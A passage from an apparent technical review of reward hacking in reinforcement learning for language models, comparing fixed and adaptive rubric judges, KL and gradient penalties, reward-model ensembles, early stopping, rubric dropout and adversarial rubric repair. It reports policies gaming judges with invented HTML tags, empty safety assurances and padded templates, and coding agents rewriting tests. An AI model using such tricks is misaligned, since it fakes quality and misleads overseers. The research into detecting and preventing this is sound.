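| EvoRubric | 45.1 | 53.8 |

Without the check, the policy still gained most of the improvement on HealthBench, but it did worse than the untrained model on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese clinical test. The self-supervised version of EvoRubrics showed a similar pattern. In both cases, the HealthBench questions came from the same collection as the training questions, and the damage from removing an anchor was much clearer on another medical test. A developer who checks only a benchmark close to the training data could miss this damage.

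An audit of 20 medical questions suggests that the check greatly slows the buildup of invalid criteria but doesn't stop it. Three annotators examined the criteria in memory after each pass through the training data. Without the check, the share they considered invalid rose from 12.1% after the first pass to 39.1% after the fourth, compared with a rise from 1.1% to 5.1% with the check.

The checking model has the same medical knowledge as the policy had before training, so it will tend to miss errors that the policy would have made at that point. The checking model agreed with the annotators on 78.5% of criteria. Four of the eight invalid criteria that remained at the end conflicted with medical facts.

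The contribution of the base criteria is less clear because none of the ablations removed them. Guan and colleagues did replace the model's base criteria with ones written by experts. When the rubrics were fixed, this raised the HealthBench score from 38.9 to 41.8. Under EvoRubric, the score was 44.6 with the experts' criteria and 45.1 with the model's, a difference small enough to be chance. Expert criteria may matter less when the method can add what the original list left out, but these results don't show that the policy would do as well without any permanent criteria.

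### The judge that never changes

Even good criteria need a judge to apply them. EvoRubrics, DynamicRubric, EvoRS and Dynalize keep the judge's weights fixed throughout training. The question of whether a fixed evaluator can keep guiding a learning policy therefore also applies to the judge, because the policy may learn to exploit it while the criteria change.

Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments show how this could happen. Their weak judge's typical errors, such as accepting partial answers, don't depend on a particular criterion, so a policy that has learned to exploit them could keep doing so under a new criterion.

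*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a policy satisfies the wording of a criterion but not its meaning. For example, it might write "I have ensured safety" without checking anything. The survey suggests that more specific criteria and more capable judges make this easier to detect. Changing the criteria can therefore help a fixed judge, which is less likely to accept a vague assurance if the criterion requires the maximum daily dose of a drug.

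DynamicRubric tested how much the choice of judge matters by pairing the same trained rubric writer with five frozen judges. Accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 50.3% with Llama-3.1-8B to 61.0% with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training the writer added 21 to 23 points with every judge, so its skill was not specific to one judge. But these tests used existing responses, and no policy had trained to exploit the judges. The paper warns that policies may learn to satisfy a particular judge's preferences.

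Li and colleagues changed the judge during training. Using an 8-billion-parameter policy on role-play, they compared EvoRS with fixed criteria for each prompt:

| Judge during training | Fixed criteria | EvoRS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.0 | 66.4 |
| RewardAnything-8B | 62.8 | 65.7 |

EvoRS did better with both judges, although its lead was smaller with the 8-billion-parameter one. Each comparison used the same frozen judge for both methods, so adapting the rest of the evaluator can help even when the judge never changes. But a longer run would give the policy more time to find the judge's weaknesses.

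Dynalize, by Baldo and colleagues, relies on two fixed models that could go wrong: the reward model and the model that checks responses for penalties. If the checking model misses a rephrased version of a bad habit, the habit can continue even though the right penalty is already on the list.

A developer could train the judge as well, but the judge would then need its own source of correction. Guan and colleagues describe Rubric-ARM, which alternates between training a rubric writer and training a judge, using recorded preferences from people or models. This corrects the judge only for the kinds of responses that the preferences cover. If the policy develops a new habit, people or another model must provide new comparisons that include it, and that model's judgements would need checking too.

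## Can a fixed evaluator be made to last?

An adaptive evaluator needs fixed parts or outside data to keep its standards from drifting. A developer could instead keep the whole evaluator fixed and change how far the policy moves, which criteria count at each step, how carefully the criteria are tested beforehand, or which tasks the policy attempts.

### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

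A reward model is most reliable on the kinds of responses it learned from, so the oldest remedy discourages the policy from leaving them. In standard RLHF, the reward for a response becomes

score − β × ln(probability under the current policy / probability under the starting policy)

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the policy has become 1,000 times as likely to write a response, the penalty is 0.69 points. The penalty can slow the loss of validity, but it doesn't prevent saturation. When all the scores in a group tie, only the penalty affects the update, and it moves the policy back towards its starting point.

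*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" (2026), because it limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not correct the reward.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured both the benefit and the drawback. They trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. One evaluator was a program that checked the answer and its format. The other replaced the answer check with a small AI judge, which could see the correct answer and gave scores from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

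| Training | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, AI judge | 1.5B, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a KL penalty, training against the judge almost destroyed the larger model's ability to solve the problems. Policies learned to get undeserved reward from the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. The penalty prevented this collapse, but it lowered the smaller model's score by eight points when the evaluator was a program on which such tricks did not work.

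The gradient penalty did better in every column. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that reward hacking often leads the policy to a narrow peak in the reward, where a slight change to the policy changes the reward a lot. Penalising large gradients steers training towards flatter regions without tying the policy to its starting point. However, their proof assumes continuous actions, while text is made of discrete tokens, and they warn that the reward can also be wrong in a flat region. For example, the penalty may offer little protection if a judge overrates all long answers equally.

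They also tried regularly resetting the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy. On a summarisation task, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a stronger reward model. The training reward model never changed, so an ordinary KL penalty can stop a policy from improving well before a fixed evaluator stops being useful. But for the strongest of the four models they tested, the win rate barely changed (82.5% to 82.0%).

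A KL penalty can also do little to stop a policy from abandoning a method that works. Suppose the starting policy solves a problem by two methods equally often, and the trained policy always uses the first. The KL divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that this explains a failure they found in mathematics training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an answer check until its accuracy on a set of competition problems peaked, then continued from that peak with various penalties. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed a decline in accuracy. With β at 1.0, accuracy held steady but did not improve.

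The policy had learned ways of solving the training problems that did not carry over to new ones. It had not exploited errors in the answer check, which was equally correct throughout. Huang and colleagues improved the policy further by adding one correct answer from the policy at its peak to every response group and adjusting the update to account for it.

### Scoring pessimistically

Several reward models can also serve as checks on each other. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and compared three ways of combining their scores. Suppose the five models score two responses:

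| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean favours A. The other two rules are pessimistic and favour B, because the models disagree about A. Pessimism prevents a mistake if A exploits a flaw that four of the models share, but it discourages a good response if A is excellent and the fifth model is wrong.

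Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to represent true quality, much as Gao and colleagues had done at a similar scale. They also mislabeled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, quality declined when they averaged the reward models' scores, but not under either pessimistic rule. In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced the decline, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a penalty 20 times larger, which made the final policy considerably worse.

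Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate a single formula:

pessimistic score = −β × ln(average of e^(−score/β))

A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. With β at 1, response A gets 1.58, which the variance rule approximates as 2.

No such formula helps when the models make the same mistake. If all five overrate padding, a padded answer gets five high scores and looks certain to be good. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the models' errors average out to zero, the gap between the policy's true reward and the best achievable shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models. If the models share a bias, a larger ensemble only leads more reliably to the policy that the bias favours. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*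 (2026) cites earlier work showing that ensembles work better when their models differ in pretraining and not only in fine-tuning, but that all the members still share some failures.

Conservative training on stored data keeps a policy close to its reference. According to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), this can make reward hacking worse once the policy trains on its own new responses.

### Stopping at the peak

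A developer can also let the policy improve freely and stop training before quality falls. It is hard to know when to stop because the training score usually keeps rising, but an outside check can help. *Rubric Dropout* trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and rubrics that averaged nearly 30 criteria. Every 20 steps, it had GPT-4o-mini grade the policy's answers to separate test questions and, as an outside check, had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, grade them too.

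On HealthBench Hard, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. The difference between the two scores, which the paper calls the proxy–gold gap, widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. If the training judge were always too generous by the same amount, its scores would have fallen when the stronger judge's did.

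Stopping at step 240 would have kept the best policy. Each call to the stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, but the total cost is relatively low because it grades only a sample of answers at intervals. However, stopping early gives up anything the policy might still have learned, and even the best policy may not be very good. In one experiment with a learned reward model, Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, and the 3-billion-parameter policy reached a win rate of 44.2% without a penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with the gradient penalty. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy did not improve when stopped early without a penalty.

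### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* then tested whether the decline would be smaller if the policy could not count on any particular criterion. At each training step, the method removes a random fraction f of a rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all 16 responses to a prompt on the same criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The selection of criteria doesn't depend on what the policy writes, so the evaluator is still fixed in the sense used here.

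Random selection changes the training signal without changing what counts as a good response. Suppose X and Y both lead their group's average by 3 weighted points. X gets its whole lead from one criterion, while Y leads by 1 point on each of three. If every criterion has a 50% chance of staying, both have an expected lead of 1.5 points. But X loses its entire lead half the time, and Y only one time in eight. In general, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation,

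- expected lead = (1 − f) × lead under the full rubric
- variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × sum of the squared leads on each criterion

The first line shrinks all expected leads by the same factor, so the order of the responses stays the same on average. The second makes the signal noisier for a response that depends on one heavily weighted criterion, with a variance of 2.25 for X and 0.75 for Y. The paper offers this as an intuition for why the method works, not as an established mechanism.

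The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. All values except the peak are averages over steps 400 to 600, after the decline has begun. The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects.

| Measure (%) | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, 30% dropped | Medicine, 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, 30% dropped | Science, 50% dropped |
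|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak score, stronger judge | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Later score, stronger judge | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Proxy–gold gap | 40.3 | 38.7 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| Overclaim fraction | 40.4 | 38.9 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.8 | 29.5 |
| Full-rubric reward in training | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 96.3 | 95.7 |

Dropout preserved quality late in training and barely lowered scores on the training rubrics. The gains came mostly from criteria that require substance, such as comparing studies or taking a patient's context into account. With the full rubric, answers to the science questions from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

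Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it. From its peak to step 600, the science score fell by 21.5 points with the full rubric and by 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. The peaks differed little, so a developer who has a strong judge to choose the checkpoint would gain only slightly from dropout. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training. Its advantage persisted in runs of two full passes through the data.

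The smaller gains may be due to chance. The paper reports two runs for only one of these dropout settings, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped. The later scores averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% for the full rubric. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are much larger than the difference between those two runs. Dropping 60% of the criteria was worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality.

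Many rubrics contain several criteria that reward the same thing. If three criteria reward the same statement, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes that reward completely only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which removes the reward half the time. In the reported comparisons, this added between 0.8 and 2.8 points to the stronger judge's score. However, the largest gain comes from the setting with two runs, and comparing the earlier runs instead gives a loss of 1.1 points.

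*Rubric Dropout* also tried the opposite approach, a simplified version of POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria whose verdicts vary most within a group. It scored 27.0% on the medical test, below the unmodified rubric's 28.2%, and had the highest overclaim fraction of any run. Increasing the spread of the scores seems to have strengthened the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

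Dropout addresses only part of the loss of validity. It can't supply a missing criterion, and a template that satisfies many criteria at once looks like Y, not X. Dropout can also make saturation worse. If only one criterion still separates a group's responses, dropping half the criteria at each step leaves the group tied in half of the steps.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Criteria that leave fewer openings would make all these precautions less necessary. RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Rubric Armor*, looks for openings by imitating a policy that exploits the rubric:

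1. An attacker, which is a language model, writes a response that should get full marks despite a serious defect.
2. The judge scores it. If it gets full marks, a second model checks that the defect is real and serious.
3. A third model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The judge confirms that the response now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria have survived.

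The process runs for at most seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris. A response that places Paris in Asia therefore gets full marks under that rubric, but the repaired one catches the mistake.

Rubrics predicted preferences more accurately when the attacker wrote a bad response than when it only described possible defects. Across nine tests, accuracy was 77.1% for the full method, 71.7% with descriptions only, and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single pass. On one set of tests, repair lengthened the rubrics only slightly, from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7.

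A rubric can also contain unnecessary criteria. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) test each proposed criterion with two comparisons. In the first, a model writes a response that meets the criterion, then edits the response so that it no longer does. This test is too easy to pass. One proposed criterion, for a question about which of three numbers is prime, required at least two separate reasoning steps. Removing the steps left a bare answer, which looked worse, so the criterion seemed valuable.

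The second comparison starts from the best response the model can write without meeting the criterion, such as a correct explanation in a single step. The model then edits this response to meet the criterion, in this case by splitting the explanation into two steps. The edit does not improve the response, so the method rejects the criterion. The method adds a criterion to the rubric only if meeting it improves the response in both comparisons.

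Yang, Pan and colleagues prove that comparing responses in this way can predict which rubric would produce the better policy, but they assume an idealised form of training in which the trained policy meets the whole rubric while differing as little as possible from the starting policy. Such a policy keeps the starting policy's relative probabilities for all responses that meet the rubric. But real training can make rare behaviours common, which is the main danger with a fixed evaluator.

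Both papers used their rubrics to train the same three small policies. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Chasing the Tail, the earlier method by Zhang and colleagues, refines criteria by comparing strong answers.

| Experiment | Policy | Before training | Single-pass rubrics | Chasing the Tail | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
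| RubricArmor | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 30.2 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
| RubricArmor | Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| Rubrics on Trial | Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Rubrics on Trial | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.1 | 31.9 | 35.7 | 38.5 |
| Rubrics on Trial | Qwen3-4B | 40.2 | 42.2 | 43.7 | 44.0 |

Across all their measures, each method came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. The margins are often small compared with other sources of variation. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, Chasing the Tail scored 31.9 in one paper and 35.7 in the other, a larger difference than RubricArmor's lead over it. Some of that difference is probably because the papers used different language models to write the rubrics.

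These methods address the loss of validity caused by missing, vague or unnecessary criteria. Their experiments compared the rubrics with others written before training, not with rubrics that change during it, and the scores of finished policies can't show whether quality peaked earlier in training. An attacker that writes one response at a time also can't reveal a habit that is harmful only when repeated, such as opening most counselling replies with "Okay". And a rubric with five equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allows only six scores, so a strong policy may quickly reach the top score however good the criteria are.

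### Checking answers with a program

A correct answer check stays valid as the policy changes because it applies the same test to every response, including kinds that nobody has written before.

This durability covers only what the program checks. Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [1, 2, 3] and [4, 9]. A function that returns the last number passes both tests. The tests are correct but incomplete, and training will reinforce the wrong function as strongly as the right one.

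Rare errors are hard to catch, but more tests help. If a faulty program fails on 2% of possible inputs, it has a 67% chance of passing 20 randomly chosen tests and a 1.8% chance of passing 200. With a trusted reference solution, a developer could draw new inputs at every step, which would vary the tests without changing the standard. This wouldn't help if the policy could access the tests. Wang and colleagues' survey lists rewriting the tests as a known exploit by coding agents.

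Programs also tend to reward only finished work, which gives an agent little guidance along the way. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews a classical result that shows how to add fixed guidance without changing which policies are best. The developer assigns each state s a value Φ(s) and adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when the agent moves from s to s′, where γ discounts later rewards. If Φ counts completed subgoals and γ is 1, the agent gains a point for completing a subgoal and loses it for undoing one, so it can't accumulate points by repeatedly completing and undoing the same subgoal.

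The guarantee assumes that the task reward is the true one, so it can't correct a faulty proxy. The bonus also doesn't break ties in GRPO when the algorithm compares only total scores, because with γ at 1 and a final state worth zero, the bonuses add up to the same total for every attempt that starts in the same state.

### Changing the tasks

When every answer in a group is correct, the simplest response is to skip the problem. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO that Huang and colleagues use as their baseline, trains only on groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. Training on a skipped problem resumes if the policy later starts to get some answers to it wrong.

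Skipping wastes more computation as the policy improves. With eight answers per problem, a policy that is right 80% of the time needs about 1.2 problems for each usable group. At 95% it needs three, and at 99% about 13. Harder problems avoid this waste, but problems the policy almost never solves waste just as much, so the tasks have to change as the policy improves, even though the evaluator stays fixed.

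Increasingly large obstacles helped in the robot experiment by Iacob and colleagues, but a policy may not learn from the hard problems it is given. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with a rule-based reward and grouped the test problems by initial difficulty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. These changes are small, but they suggest that an algorithm can favour easy problems even when its evaluator is correct.

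Some ways of choosing problems exclude the hardest ones. The method Huang and colleagues propose needs a correct answer from the reference policy for every group, so it leaves out any problem that policy gets wrong on every attempt.

Changing the tasks addresses saturation, and it works best when tied responses are equally good. With a rubric, tied responses may still differ in ways the criteria don't cover, such as whether a video script's plot makes sense. Skipping the prompt then wastes a chance to learn. Harder prompts can make the scores vary more, but they can't correct what the evaluator rewards. A more demanding story prompt would not have stopped the policy from writing "galactic" if the reward model still gave stories with that word higher scores.
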